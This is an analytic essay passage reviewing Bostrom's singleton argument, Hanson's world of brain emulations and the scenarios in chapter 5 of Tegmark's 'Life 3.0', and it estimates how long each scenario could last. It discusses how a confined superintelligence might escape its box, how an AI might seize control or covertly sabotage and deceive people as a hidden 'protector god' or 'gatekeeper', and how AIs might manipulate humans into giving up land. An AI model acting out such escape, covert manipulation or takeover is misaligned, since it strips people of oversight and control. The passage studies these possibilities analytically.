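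Digital minds lack this protection, and participants in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18* debated how to provide it. One came close to Bostrom's 2004 conclusion that enforcing limits on copying would most likely require a singleton. Another proposed treating a person and all their copies as one legal unit, with one vote and a guaranteed income, so that anyone who made too many copies would impoverish only their own unit.

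The proposal removes the incentive to copy oneself to get a larger share of the common pool, but it doesn't protect the cautious. A critic replied that units that spend their income on comfort would have to defend it against units that spend theirs on work and competition. The proposer assumed a monopoly of force to prevent such attacks, but the critic said this leads back to a singleton. A separate monopoly within each country would not be a singleton, but it would bring back the competition between countries that Bostrom had described in 2004.

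### How many rulers could become one

Bostrom discusses how a multipolar world might later turn into a singleton through conquest, another technological jump, or a treaty.

Conquest requires a power that is strong enough and willing to use its strength. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to impose a world government. Bostrom suspects that an AI in a similar position would be less restrained, because it might not share human leaders' aversion to risk or face the same political constraints. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls it implausible that several groups could hold a decisive advantage at different times without using it to entrench themselves. The American case is a partial counterexample, but it is only one case, and historians can dispute whether the advantage was decisive.

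Uploads might also make large empires easier to run. A human conqueror has to worry about disloyal generals and officials, but copies of one mind might share its aims and accept deletion to advance them. Carl Shulman called such groups superorganisms. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson read Shulman's paper as a supporting argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Loyalty between copies would not remove conflict between groups copied from different people, so the argument supports fewer, larger powers more directly than a single ruler.

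A second technological jump could give someone a decisive lead even if the first did not. For example, uploads might come first and artificial superintelligence later. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* observed that AI research would continue in a world of uploads, so that world might not stay multipolar for long. Another suggested that redistribution and population growth could leave nobody with enough capital for hard AI research. That safeguard seems fragile, since a few owners could still be very rich even if the average person were poor.

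A treaty would be the most attractive route. In the passage that *Superintelligence* quotes, Bostrom says that international collaboration could prevent wars and arms races, allow time to vet new AI designs, and guarantee a standard of living, with some form of population control. But getting the parties to comply would be difficult. They might jointly build a superintelligence to enforce the treaty, but each would need to be sure the others had not built it to favour themselves.

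Bostrom presents these as possibilities and does not predict that a multipolar world would end. But he describes several ways for many rulers to become one and gives much less attention to how a singleton might break up. If the yearly chance of unification doesn't fall fast enough, and a singleton never breaks up, a multipolar world is bound to become a singleton eventually. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a singleton never breaks up, which relies on the earlier claims about goal retention and the absence of opposition.

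### Hanson's world of uploads

Grace calls Hanson perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely. *The Age of Em* assumes that people learn to scan and run human brains before they understand them well enough to redesign them, and before anyone builds comparable AI in another way. These emulations, which Hanson calls "ems", compete for work, and because copying them is cheap, their wages fall to about the cost of running them.

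Hanson's central estimates are that a typical em runs about 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, the economy doubles every month or so, and the era lasts a year or two. He bases them partly on the foraging, farming and industrial eras. Each grew much faster than the one before, and the first two ended after a limited number of doublings. Monthly doubling would make the economy about 4,000 times as large after one year and 17 million times as large after two. Because there are so few past eras to extrapolate from, his estimate of the next era's length is a rough guess.

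Hanson therefore judges the em world to be transient, though he says little about what would follow it. In a passage that Grace quotes, he asks readers to think of it as "the next great era" after industry and to study the lives of its inhabitants before disowning them. Whether humanity continues through this transition or is replaced during it depends on whether ems count as our descendants.

Biological humans in Hanson's book can't compete for jobs and have to retire. Those without assets, insurance or help could starve, while those who own shares, land or other assets live on the returns. If $1,000 grew with an economy that doubled every month, it would be worth about $4.1 million after a year. Retired owners could spend freely and still get richer, even as the human share of the economy shrank.

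Ems would need a reason to leave human property alone. Hanson compares humans to today's retirees, whom workers support rather than rob. Ems would also share many legal and financial institutions with humans, so seizing human wealth could make their own less secure. This is a claim of self-enforcing stability, and recent arguments that trade protects humans rely on a version of it. The claim is weaker if ems can easily separate human property from their own, as settlers in North America did when they took land from indigenous peoples while keeping secure property rights among themselves.

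### Whose years to count

Hanson's estimates make the word "short-lived" ambiguous. The time an era lasts for a mind is its calendar length multiplied by the mind's speed:

| Who is counting | Speed relative to a human | Era of one calendar year | Era of two calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biological human | 1 | 1 year | 2 years |
| A typical em | 1,000 | 1,000 years | 2,000 years |
| An em slowed to save money | 1/10 | about 5 weeks | about 10 weeks |

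Hanson expects retired ems to run at lower speeds because this is much cheaper, so even ems would not agree on how long the era lasted.

A human would see a brief explosion of growth, but a typical em would see something close to stagnation, because it experiences a calendar month as about 83 years. An economy that doubles every 83 years grows by less than 1% a year, slower than many countries today. The em could reasonably call its society old and settled while a human called it a passing phase. At the same speed, the 10,000 years in the title of Tegmark's chapter would pass in ten calendar years.

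The same arithmetic applies to human supervision of fast AIs. If a genie runs 1,000 times faster than its operator, an hour's wait for approval takes about six weeks of the genie's time. The daily check-in that Grace thought workable would come once every 2.7 years of that time. Competitors can do more work during each wait as the speed gap grows, so a supervisory role that is practical for slow AIs may not last once AIs are faster.

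Estimating how long an arrangement will last also requires deciding whether its risks build up over calendar time or em time. Suppose the laws protecting human property have a 0.1% chance of failing each year. Their chance of surviving a two-year era is 99.8% if that means a calendar year, but about 14% if it means a year of em time. Asteroids and earthquakes follow calendar time, while lawmaking, fraud and plotting happen at the speed of the minds that do them. Building weapons and power stations would fall somewhere in between, since physical processes limit how fast even a quick mind can construct things.

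Hanson's retired humans would need their property rights to hold for only a year or two of their own lives, but to the ems that period could feel about as long as the time since the Roman Empire. Throughout it, the ems would have to respect the claims of a group they no longer needed.

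## 2017: the Tegmark scenarios that might not last

Hanson described one world in detail and expected it to last a year or two. In chapter 5 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark described twelve worlds, many of them briefly, and considered what might happen to them over the next 10,000 years. He doubted that three of the more hopeful ones would last. In the libertarian utopia, people live alongside many superintelligences under property law. In the egalitarian utopia, people have abolished property and nobody has built a superintelligence. In the enslaved god scenario, people keep a superintelligence locked up and use what it invents.

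Some of Tegmark's doubts describe a process that would end a scenario. Others make only the much weaker point that nobody has given a good reason for the scenario to last.

### A list built around what people want

At the end of chapter 4, Tegmark calls "what will happen" a trick question, because the people who build AI have a great deal of influence over the answer. He would rather ask what should happen. Chapter 5 therefore opens with seven questions about the reader's own preferences:

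1. Should there be superintelligence?
2. Should humans still exist, or should they become cyborgs or uploads, or give way to something else?
3. Should humans or machines be in control?
4. Should AIs be conscious?
5. Should we maximise good experiences, minimise suffering, or let this sort itself out?
6. Should life spread into the cosmos?
7. Should a civilization strive for a purpose the reader sympathises with, or is it enough that future beings seem content, even with goals the reader finds banal?

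Someone could answer all seven questions about a world that lasted only two weeks. The third question is closest to how Bostrom classifies outcomes, but it leaves out how long anyone should stay in control. The Future of Life Institute also didn't ask any of the 14,866 respondents to its survey which worlds would last.

Tegmark chose the twelve scenarios to span the range of possibilities, but he admits that the list is incomplete and that many entries give little detail. A table in the book describes each scenario in a sentence or two. Conn copied these descriptions almost word for word, so the phrases "forever stymied" and "permanently curtailed" are Tegmark's own. A second table covers the scenarios' properties, but Tegmark explains why he doubts that a world would last in the prose on each scenario.

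The chapter ends with a summary that groups the scenarios by what happens to superintelligence and to humanity:

| What happens | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence coexists with people because they force it to | Enslaved god |
| Superintelligence coexists with people because it wants to | Libertarian utopia, benevolent dictator, protector god, zookeeper |
| An AI prevents superintelligence | Gatekeeper |
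| A human surveillance state prevents it | 1984 |
| People deliberately forget the technology | Reversion |
| People have no incentive to build it | Egalitarian utopia |
| AIs replace humanity | Conquerors, descendants |
| Humanity dies out and nothing replaces it | Self-destruction |

This comes close to explaining what keeps each world as it is, but for two of the three worlds considered here, the explanation differs from the one in the main text. In the summary, Tegmark counts the machines of the libertarian utopia as friendly, while in the longer description he relies on property rights. He also attributes the absence of superintelligence in the egalitarian utopia to a lack of incentives, although he had earlier called it unexplained.

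### Libertarian utopia

Tegmark divides this Earth into three kinds of zone. Machine zones have no biological life and contain enormous robot-run factories and computing centres, where many superintelligences compete and collaborate. In mixed zones, humans live among robots, cyborgs and uploads, and most minds are software that can move between computers, copy itself or merge with others. A small fraction of humans live in human-only zones, which ban enhanced people and any machine with at least human-level general intelligence. Life there is much like today's, but with little poverty and cures for most diseases.

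The superintelligences are so far ahead that nobody else can challenge them. They have agreed on a system of government whose only rule is to protect the private property of every intelligent being, including humans. The human-only zones exist because groups of people banded together early on and forbade selling property there to non-humans.

The wealth gap between the machines and people in the human-only zones is far larger than the gap between Bill Gates and a homeless beggar. These people are still better off than most people today, because their economy has little to do with that of the machines. In the mixed zones, land is extremely expensive because it is the only thing humans own that the machines want to buy. Most human landowners there have sold a small part of their land to AIs in return for a permanent basic income for themselves, their offspring and their uploads.

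Bostrom's 2004 objection to guaranteed incomes applies to the uploads, who could copy themselves faster than anyone could pay them. The AIs would have to limit copying, limit the payments or default, but the only law in this world is about property.

Tegmark gives one reason why this world might never arrive, though it has no bearing on how long the world would last. The world is full of cyborgs and uploads, and he reports that most AI researchers expect these to be harder to build than a superhuman AI designed from scratch, just as mechanical birds turned out to be harder to build than aeroplanes. (Hanson's forecast assumes the reverse.) Once superintelligence exists, it isn't obvious that anyone will ever make uploads.

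### The balance between the machines

Tegmark writes that even if this world did come about, "it's not clear that it would be stable and last". He first asks why the balance of power between several superintelligences should hold for millennia, when the AIs might merge or the smartest might take over. He doesn't argue that either event is likely.

The details of the scenario make his worry more serious. Its software minds can merge easily, and property law sets no limit on how rich one of them can become. Suppose two AIs start out equal and neither steals anything, but the wealth of one grows by 0.1% a year relative to the other's. It will be 2.7 times as rich after 1,000 years and about 22,000 times as rich after 10,000. In practice the lead would probably change hands many times, but over such a long period, only one lead has to grow large enough for the AI that holds it to win a fight.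 Even then, the balance could survive if defence were much easier than attack. Assadi raised this possibility against Bostrom, but Tegmark doesn't discuss it here.

The property rule began as an agreement between machines that could harm one another, and it also covered humans, who could harm nobody. If one machine came to rule alone, no other machine could hold it to the agreement, and humans would keep their property only as long as that machine wanted them to.

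### Why machines would respect human property

Tegmark next asks why the machines should respect human property, or keep humans around at all. The machines need nothing from humans and can do all human work better and more cheaply, so they lose one reason for peace, the gains from trade. That alone doesn't give them a reason to take anything, but in this scenario humans own land that the machines want.

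However, an AI that seized human land might make every other AI less sure of keeping its own property. Hanson had used this argument to explain why ems would leave human retirees alone, and writers who have defended human property rights since 2024 rely on something similar. Tegmark doesn't consider it in this chapter. This worry would protect humans only while there were several AIs, so the argument works only if his first doubt can be answered.

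The futurist Ray Kurzweil offered a different reason for optimism, that AIs would respect humans for having given rise to them. Tegmark thinks this wrongly assumes that machines would feel humanlike gratitude. He adds that even humans, who do feel gratitude, use birth control and so thwart the goals of their DNA, which he calls our "intellectual creator".

The comparison with DNA is a bit unfair to Kurzweil. Genes cannot plan, while people who build an AI can try to give it goals that include respect for humans. Tegmark is right that we can't assume gratitude would come without effort, but builders might be able to instill something like it on purpose, and his own summary lists this world among those with friendly AIs. As with the question about the balance of power, the scenario's stability is unproven, and how much that matters depends on how good people become at choosing an AI's goals.

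### Selling the land and running out of people

The last two doubts are stronger because they apply even if the machines never break the law. AIs with superhuman persuasion could talk people into selling land in return for a life of luxury. In the human-only zones, where such sales are illegal, the AIs could encourage political campaigns to legalize them. Tegmark notes that even a committed opponent of technology might sell some land to save a sick child or to become immortal.

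This is the kind of institution Greif and Laitin described, where what people do under its rules brings about its end. The effect can also be very slow. If humans sold 1% of their remaining land in each 30-year generation and never bought any back, they would still have 72% after 1,000 years, but only 3.5% after 10,000. People could slow this down by putting land in trusts that may not sell it. But opponents of a ban on sales would need to overturn it only once, and land bought by a superintelligence is unlikely to come back on the market.

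It is less clear that the scenario would then have ended. If it requires only that humans and superintelligences coexist peacefully under property law, a single human village surrounded by machine zones would be enough. If it requires humans to keep a meaningful share, it would have ended long before. Tegmark doesn't say which he means, and Bostrom's 2004 paper left the same choice open.

His final doubt is that humans who are educated, entertained and busy may have too few children, as was already happening in Japan and Germany. He thinks this "could drive humans extinct in just a few millennia". The arithmetic is easy to check. If each generation is a fraction *f* of the size of the one before, ten billion people dwindle to one after ln(10¹⁰) / ln(1/*f*) generations. With 30-year generations, and taking 2.1 children per woman as the replacement rate, this gives:

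| Size of each generation relative to the last | Children per woman | Years until one person is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9 | about 6,600 |
| 80% | 1.7 | about 3,100 |
| Two thirds | 1.4 | about 1,700 |
| 50% | just over 1 | about 1,000 |

So "a few millennia" is about right for a moderately low birthrate, and slightly too long for a very low one. At two thirds of the replacement rate, the population would fall to a thousand people after about 1,200 years.

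The weak point is the assumption that the birthrate stays low in every group for dozens of generations. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a community that grows by 10% each generation and whose children stay in it, while everyone else reproduces at two thirds of replacement. The population would fall to about 60 million after some 500 years and then recover. After 1,700 years it would reach around 2.2 billion, nearly all descended from that community. Grace made the general point in 2015 that selection would eventually increase the population. Tegmark compares the human-only zones to the Amish, who are known for their large families.

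Longer lives would also slow the population decline, and people in this scenario can buy immortality. Falling birthrates could end the libertarian utopia, but probably not on their own. Perhaps machines would also have to keep finding ways to make having children less appealing.

Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna* describes a more brutal version. As Tegmark retells it, AI in a libertarian economy makes most Americans unemployable, and they live out their lives in dreary robot-run housing projects. Birth control medication in the water keeps them from having children, so the population shrinks and the rich get larger shares of the wealth. Tegmark uses the story as an example of the suffering that might occur in a world where property is the only sacred principle. The suffering itself would not make such a world unstable, because the people who suffer would have no power to change it.

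### Egalitarian utopia

*Manna* also describes a much happier society, which Tegmark used as the basis for his egalitarian utopia. In that utopia, humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace because they have abolished property and guaranteed everyone an income. No superintelligence exists, and people control their own future.

The economy extends the idea of open-source software, which anyone can copy at no cost, to physical goods. People in this world have abolished patents, copyrights and trademarks, and they share their designs freely. When someone wants a house, a car or a computer, robots build it from a free design, and they recycle the material when the owner tires of it. The robots also build enough solar and wind plants to make energy essentially free.

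Some scarcity remains, because a few people might ask for enormous amounts of land or goods. The government therefore gives everyone a monthly income to spend on products and rent. This income meets any reasonable need, so people have little reason to earn more. Trying to would also be almost hopeless, because entrepreneurs would be competing with free designs and free robot labour.

Brain argues that such a society would be more inventive than ours. Money didn't motivate Einstein to discover relativity or Linus Torvalds to write the Linux operating system, and many people today are too busy earning a living to create anything. Freed from chores, scientists and inventors produce better technology than today's. One of their inventions is Vertebrane, a network that connects people's brains through implants. Its users can share experiences, or read a book while the system exercises their bodies.

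Tegmark thinks this world "may be unstable and untenable in the long term", because continuing progress would eventually produce superintelligence and turn this world into one of his other scenarios. *Manna* doesn't explain why humans still do the inventing, and Tegmark sees several signs in the book that this wouldn't last. Vertebrane keeps improving and might become superintelligent itself. Many people, called Vites, live almost entirely in virtual reality while the system feeds and washes their bodies. New technology will soon let them live longer as brains without bodies. Uploading would be a natural next step, and then nothing obvious would prevent Vites from expanding their minds until they could improve themselves and set off an intelligence explosion.

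That last step is even closer than Tegmark suggests. His table lists uploads among the inhabitants of the egalitarian utopia, so the technology to remove the brain's limits on intelligence is already in use when the scenario begins.

The argument is that a process would end this world, and most of that process follows from features that make the world attractive. People invent more because they are free to follow their curiosity. Designs are free, so one group's breakthrough is available to all. Computers cost almost nothing, so a small team could get many of them. The lack of incentives mentioned in Tegmark's summary is a poor defence, because Brain's main point is that people invent without being paid.

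The argument assumes that superintelligence is possible, that progress will continue, and that nobody can stop it. The last assumption is the easiest to question, because Vertebrane could help to enforce a ban. In *Manna*, its computers already monitor what everyone sees and hears, and can briefly take away a person's control over their muscles if a crime seems imminent. If building a superintelligence were a crime, the same system could prevent it. But that would mean entrusting enforcement to a network that might become superintelligent itself, and giving whoever ran it enormous power over everyone else. Tegmark's remedy is the gatekeeper, a superintelligence whose only task is to prevent the creation of another.

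The Vites could also end this world without any superintelligence, because they seem uninterested in having physical children. If everyone became a Vite, Tegmark writes, humanity would go out in "a blaze of glory and virtual bliss". The same outcome could come gradually. If a fifth of each generation became childless Vites and the rest only replaced themselves, each generation would be 80% of the size of the last, and a population of ten billion would die out in about 3,100 years. The objection about growing communities applies here too, since the descendants would come from people who resisted virtual reality.

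Which of the other scenarios would follow is an open question. A Vite who became superintelligent would start with human memories and attachments, and might rule kindly. If Vertebrane became superintelligent first, it might keep the goals it was built for, which were looking after bodies and preventing crime. The judgment that this world would end is therefore much better supported than any guess about what would replace it.

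### Several enslaved gods

In the enslaved god scenario, humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce extraordinary technology and wealth. Tegmark explains that this is attractive because people could have the benefits of superintelligence and remain in charge. He thinks some AI researchers are aiming for this by default when they work on "the control problem" or on "boxing", which means isolating an AI from the outside world. He quotes Tom Dietterich, who said "Machines are our slaves" in a 2015 interview while president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

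In the first case he considers, several groups of humans each control their own superintelligence. He says this might prove "rather unstable and short-lived". Whoever believed they had the strongest AI would be tempted to strike first, and the resulting war could leave only one enslaved god. The weaker side would be tempted to put victory ahead of keeping its AI confined, so the AI might escape.

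A first strike can be tempting even if both sides would prefer peace. Suppose each side values victory at 1, lasting peace at 0.7 and defeat at 0. A side that strikes first wins 60% of the time, and a side that waits and is attacked wins 40% of the time. If *s* is the chance that the other side will attack, waiting is worth 0.7(1 − *s*) + 0.4*s* and striking is worth 0.6, so striking is better when *s* is above one third. If the side that strikes first wins 65% of the time, and its victim only 35%, striking is better when *s* is above one seventh. Each side also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives it more reason to suspect an attack.

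This is a positive reason to expect instability, although it depends on the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades as nuclear rivals without a first strike, partly because the victim could have retaliated. The threat of retaliation could also deter attacks between enslaved gods if neither could disarm the other. But that balance would be harder to maintain when both sides' weapons might change completely within a month. The threat also wouldn't reduce the weaker side's temptation to cut corners, because the danger in doing so comes from its own AI.

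The controllers might also agree to merge their projects, one of the ways Bostrom described in 2014 for many powers to become one. A merger would be far better than war, but it would still end the arrangement with several enslaved gods. The verdict that such an arrangement would be short-lived is hedged, and it is among the best supported in the chapter.

### One enslaved god

The rest of Tegmark's discussion covers a single enslaved AI. Its controllers have no rivals, so they have no reason to strike first or to hurry. The remaining threats come from the AI, its inventions and the controllers themselves.

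A breakout could happen simply because it is hard to prevent. Tegmark opens the book with a story about the Omega Team, a group that secretly builds an AI called Prometheus and goes to great lengths to contain it. Prometheus has no internet connection. When the Omegas use other people's machines to run software that Prometheus wrote, they run it inside a simulated computer that deletes everything after each task, so the software can't learn over time. They also avoid selling computer games, which would need full access to the buyer's machine.

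Such precautions mean giving up some of the AI's technology. The more people fear a breakout, the more they have to give up, and the safest policy is to use only what they can understand and build for themselves. Tegmark concludes that this world would have less advanced technology than one with a free superintelligence. There would be constant pressure to relax the rules. If the controllers adopted 100 inventions a year that they didn't fully understand, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of enabling an escape, their chance of getting through a century without an escape would be 37%. Adopting nothing they didn't understand would avoid this particular risk, but they would have to keep to that policy even when the AI offered cures for their children's diseases.

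How hard the AI tries to escape depends on what it wants. Tegmark discusses several ways to make its captivity more ethical, but only partly explores how they would affect how long it lasts. One is to let the AI create and enjoy a virtual world, as long as it spends some of its computing power on human problems. He points out that this might make escape more likely, since the AI could use outside computers to improve its virtual world. He also suggests that an AI might be happy in its role because its makers programmed it to be. Confinement would then hardly matter, since the arrangement would last as long as the AI still preferred it.

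People might also let the AI go. Tegmark mentions that the Omegas' story leads to an enslaved god if Prometheus never breaks out and its makers never liberate it, but he doesn't explore the possibility of liberation. He does recount how slave owners, from Aristotle to the American politician John C. Calhoun, have justified slavery. Most of the world eventually rejected their arguments, and over thousands of years people might come to reject holding a conscious AI captive too. A movement to free the AI wouldn't depend on the AI plotting, though the AI would have every reason to help.

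The AI's inventions are dangerous even if the AI stays confined. Tegmark describes a race between the growing power of this technology and the wisdom with which the controllers use it. If wisdom falls behind, the scenario could end in self-destruction or a breakout. He doesn't argue that wisdom must grow more slowly than power, and controllers without competitors could also slow the race by asking for fewer inventions. For a single enslaved god, this hazard is therefore serious but less inevitable than the race between rivals.

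### The people holding the key

Even if the controllers avoid both disasters, Tegmark worries that noble goals could turn into horrible ones over a few generations. This would not end the scenario, because in his table humans may use the enslaved god for good or bad. But people who chose the scenario for its founders' good intentions would end up with something they never wanted.

Good government would have to guard against this, and he lists four respects in which it must find a balance:

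| Aspect | Danger on one side | Danger on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Centralization | A single leader may become corrupt, and succession is risky | Shared rule is less efficient |
| Inner threats | A group or one leader gathers too much power | Power breaks up into bureaucracy and fragments |
| Outer threats | Outsiders, including the AI, change the leadership's values | A closed leadership fails to learn and adapt |
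| Goal stability | Goals drift until utopia becomes dystopia | Fixed goals no longer suit new technology |

The remark about succession is the easiest to turn into a positive argument for instability. If leaders served for 25 years each, there would be 400 successions in 10,000 years. If each succession had a 99% chance of going well, the chance that all of them would go well is about 2%. Longer lives would help by making successions rarer, but they would also keep a bad leader in office for longer.

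Tegmark shows that a government can fail by concentrating power too much or too little. Most working systems can fail in either of two directions, but they can still last for years if people correct small errors, as a competent crew does to keep a ship on course. To show that the government would fail, Tegmark would need to give a reason why errors would grow faster than people correct them.

Under outer threats, the table counts the AI among the outsiders. The AI is cleverer than the people deciding how far to listen to it, it may want them to decide differently, and they consult it constantly because that is its purpose. The pressure on them would therefore be mostly in one direction and might never stop. A closed leadership would be safer from persuasion, but it would also get less use out of the AI.

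Goal stability is harder to judge because some change is necessary, and the people living through it may not be able to tell whether they are adapting or going astray. That makes good government difficult to design, but it doesn't show that a government would fail by any particular date.

Tegmark's historical example is the Catholic Church. He calls it the most successful organization in history because it is the only one to have survived for two millennia, while most fall apart after years or decades. Some people criticize it for too much goal stability because it still opposes contraception, while conservative cardinals see too little and argue that it has lost its way. He concludes that anyone who likes the enslaved god scenario should regard research into long-lasting government as one of the most urgent challenges of our time.

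The Church's survival is slightly more encouraging than Tegmark suggests. If half of all organizations failed every 50 years, whatever their age, the chance of one lasting 2,000 years would be about one in a trillion. Far fewer than a trillion organizations have existed, so some must be much sturdier than average, or grow sturdier as they age. People designing a government for the enslaved-god scenario could try to find out which features help organizations last.

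The Church, however, is a less reassuring model for guarding a superintelligence. It has lasted because it could recover from schisms, rival popes and the loss of much of Europe to the Reformation. The guardians of an enslaved god would have to avoid even one serious lapse for five times as long as the Church has existed, because an escaped superintelligence could stop them from locking it up again.

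## 2017: the Tegmark scenarios held in place by a ruler, and those that end human history

In the enslaved god scenario, people have to guard a superintelligence. In four other scenarios from chapter 5 of *Life 3.0*, a free superintelligence does the guarding. The gatekeeper stops anyone from building a second superintelligence, the protector god secretly helps people, the benevolent dictator openly governs them, and the zookeeper keeps some of them as a curiosity. In a fifth, 1984, a human surveillance state holds similar power. Tegmark raises far fewer doubts about whether these five would last than he does about the utopias, but he also gives fewer reasons to think they would. The remaining scenarios are reversion, in which people lose modern technology, and three in which humanity dies out.

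### The gatekeeper

Tegmark's remedy for the instability of the egalitarian utopia is the gatekeeper, an idea he credits to his colleague Anthony Aguirre. Its only goal would be to prevent the creation of a rival superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. He thinks this might let humans stay in charge of their utopia "rather indefinitely", perhaps even as life spreads through the cosmos.

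The gatekeeper would watch for attempts to build a rival, using the least intrusive surveillance it could, and would step up its response only when milder measures failed:

1. It spreads ideas that praise human self-determination and warn against superintelligence.
2. It discourages researchers who pursue superintelligence anyway.
3. It distracts them.
4. It sabotages their work, for example by using nanotechnology to erase their progress from their computers and their memories.

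Even the sabotage might go unnoticed. That helps the ban to last, because people are unlikely to resist something they don't know about.

It is reasonable to say that the ban would last "rather indefinitely", but not that human rule would. Tegmark says that the gatekeeper would be indifferent to everything else people do, and would let them cause great suffering or even go extinct. He also argues that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war is probably higher than one in a thousand if people keep behaving as they do now. Even at one in a thousand, the chance of such a war within 10,000 years is about 99.995%. He adds that most scientists guess a nuclear war would leave some survivors. But if even 5% of these wars killed everyone, humanity would have only a 61% chance of lasting 10,000 years. The citizens of an egalitarian utopia may well be more peaceful than today's states, but the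 gatekeeper would not help them keep the peace.

The gatekeeper also wouldn't stop people from retreating into virtual reality and having no children, as the Vites do in *Manna*. If humanity died out, the gatekeeper would be left alone on Earth. None of the twelve scenarios describes this future, because in the self-destruction scenario nobody builds a superintelligence.

The uploads in the egalitarian utopia pose another difficulty because they could expand their own minds, and the gatekeeper would have to decide how much expansion turns a citizen into a rival. Conn's one-line description of the gatekeeper's world includes cyborgs and helper robots of slightly subhuman intelligence, but not uploads. If the gatekeeper had to forbid uploading to be safe, it would preserve a somewhat different society from the one it was built to protect.

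Space settlement makes the ban harder to enforce. Tegmark notes that if settling the cosmos requires the help of a superintelligence, the gatekeeper might trap people in the Solar System forever. If people could leave without such help, the gatekeeper would have to follow them. Exchanging messages with even the nearest star takes more than eight years, while the intelligence explosion in his story of the Omega Team takes days. Each settlement would therefore need its own gatekeeper, able to act alone. That gatekeeper would also be a superintelligence, so the original would need a goal that exempted its copies, and would have to be sure that they stayed loyal.

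### Three rulers that take an interest in people

The protector god wants people to be happy, and it acts only in ways that preserve their feeling of control over their destiny. It therefore hides, and people mistake its interventions for luck. Tegmark suggests that in the 1930s it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It would also prevent an accidental nuclear war, which the gatekeeper would not, and might give people ideas for useful inventions while they sleep. He likens it to Goertzel's AI Nanny, except that it hides, but doesn't mention the planned handover that made some versions of the Nanny temporary.

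Tegmark doesn't say how long this would last, but some of his details bear on it. Hiding gets easier as the AI's technology improves, and the AI may hold back human technology to keep its lead. The yearly risk of discovery could therefore keep falling, as it must for the arrangement to have a real chance of lasting forever. But evidence of the AI's interventions would accumulate. To stay hidden, the AI has to let some preventable suffering happen, much as British codebreakers let some German submarine attacks go ahead to protect their secret. The codebreakers had to do this for only a few years, whereas over several thousand years a good statistician might notice that humanity escapes disaster more often than chance would explain.

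The protector god AI would keep its power even if people discovered it. It could erase their memory of the discovery, or start to rule openly and become a benevolent dictator.

The benevolent dictator is an AI that tries to work out what utopia would be for humans, given their evolved preferences, and provides it. Everyone knows that it rules, and everyone wears a bracelet or an implant that can monitor, punish, sedate or execute them. The AI divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including learning, art, parties, wildlife and particular religions. Each sector can have its own rules, and someone who breaks one can usually choose to leave for good instead of being punished. A few rules apply everywhere, including bans on harming people, making weapons and trying to create a rival superintelligence.

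Some people still resent the limits on how many children they may have, or want to impose their morals on other sectors. They keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. The AI holds the arrangement in place as its enforcer, and the discontent Tegmark describes does not threaten it.

Tegmark also describes a slower problem, in which more and more people move to sectors where they can have any experience they want, and many find their lives pleasant but meaningless. In the Julian Barnes story he cites for comparison, the hero eventually asks to be annihilated. Tegmark treats the loss of meaning as a drawback and doesn't suggest that it would end the society. But it could, because a ruler that cared about human flourishing might conclude that people need to feel in charge, and go into hiding. The dictator would then have become a protector god without changing its goal. The chapter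 doesn't rule out a switch in either direction, so either scenario may be less durable than the kindly AI behind it.

The zookeeper AI keeps people for its own purposes, which Tegmark compares to humans' reasons for keeping pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. In another version, its makers designed it to keep at least a billion people safe and happy. It does this by confining them to a kind of factory with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and it uses the rest of the Earth for something else.

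The main reason Tegmark gives for expecting the AI to keep people at all is that they would use very little of its resources. A billion people who each used 10 kilowatts, about as much as an American uses now, would need about one part in 40 trillion of the Sun's output. Their share of the AI's energy would shrink further as it expanded to other stars. But this only removes a reason to get rid of people, and the AI still needs some reason to keep them. Curiosity is a weak one, since after a thousand years of watching, it may have learned everything about humans that it wanted to know. The second version is more stable because the AI is designed to keep people alive. Tegmark doesn't compare the two versions on this point or say how long either would last.

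### What all four depend on

In chapter 4, Tegmark explains stable hierarchies using the Nash equilibrium, game theory's term for a self-enforcing arrangement. The condition has to hold between the levels of a hierarchy as well as within them. For example, citizens who get too little from obeying their government may overthrow it. He thinks a united world would "probably" be a stable equilibrium even with present technology. In the world he imagines, everybody shares a language, a culture, values and a level of prosperity, and nations have police but no armies.

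This balance between levels is missing under the four AIs. People cannot gain by rebelling, however little the AI gives them. The AI doesn't need them, so it treats them well only if its goal requires it. All four scenarios therefore last only as long as the AI keeps the goal it started with. For the gatekeeper, Tegmark stipulates that its makers build in a goal that survives its self-improvement.

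In chapter 7, he is much less confident that anyone could do this. He divides the problem into getting an AI to learn human goals, adopt them, and retain them. To get the AI to adopt them, people have to install the goals after it is clever enough to understand them but before it is powerful enough to refuse. A fast intelligence explosion could leave only days or hours to do this.

The argument for goal retention is the one Bostrom used for his singleton, that an AI has a reason to protect whatever goal it has. Tegmark traces it to a 2008 essay by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He suggests that few people would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would make them want to kill their loved ones.

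He then gives several reasons for doubt:

- **Growing up:** Children become more intelligent as they grow up, and their goals change. Few adults are still keen to watch *Teletubbies*. Tegmark knows of no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence, and sees possible hints that cleverer minds change their goals more.
- **Learning about the world:** An AI told to get as many souls as possible into heaven might discover that there are no souls. It might likewise find that a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible is undefined.
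- **Learning about itself:** An AI that understands where its goals came from may come to disregard them, and here he returns to his comparison with birth control. He asks readers to imagine that ants had built them to improve anthills, and whether they would spend the rest of their lives doing so.

The first and third examples seem weaker than the second. Omohundro's argument is about agents that can inspect their own goals and protect them from change, which a child can't do. The child may also have wanted to be entertained all along, a goal that most adults keep. In the birth control example, evolution gave people appetites that usually led to children, but people never adopted their genes' goal, so they did not abandon it. This shows that a maker can fail to install its intended goal, which is a serious worry about adoption but little evidence about retention. The example of the souls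 is harder to answer, because even an AI determined to keep its goal would find nothing left to pursue.

If that is the main danger, some of the four rulers are more exposed to it than others. The protector god has to preserve people's feeling of control over their destiny, and the dictator has to work out what human utopia is. A much better theory of the mind might show that either idea is confused. A zookeeper that must keep a billion humans happy would have to decide which heavily altered descendants still count as human. The gatekeeper seems most likely to keep its goal, which is the simplest of the four and doesn't include human survival. Even that goal needs a definition of superintelligence.

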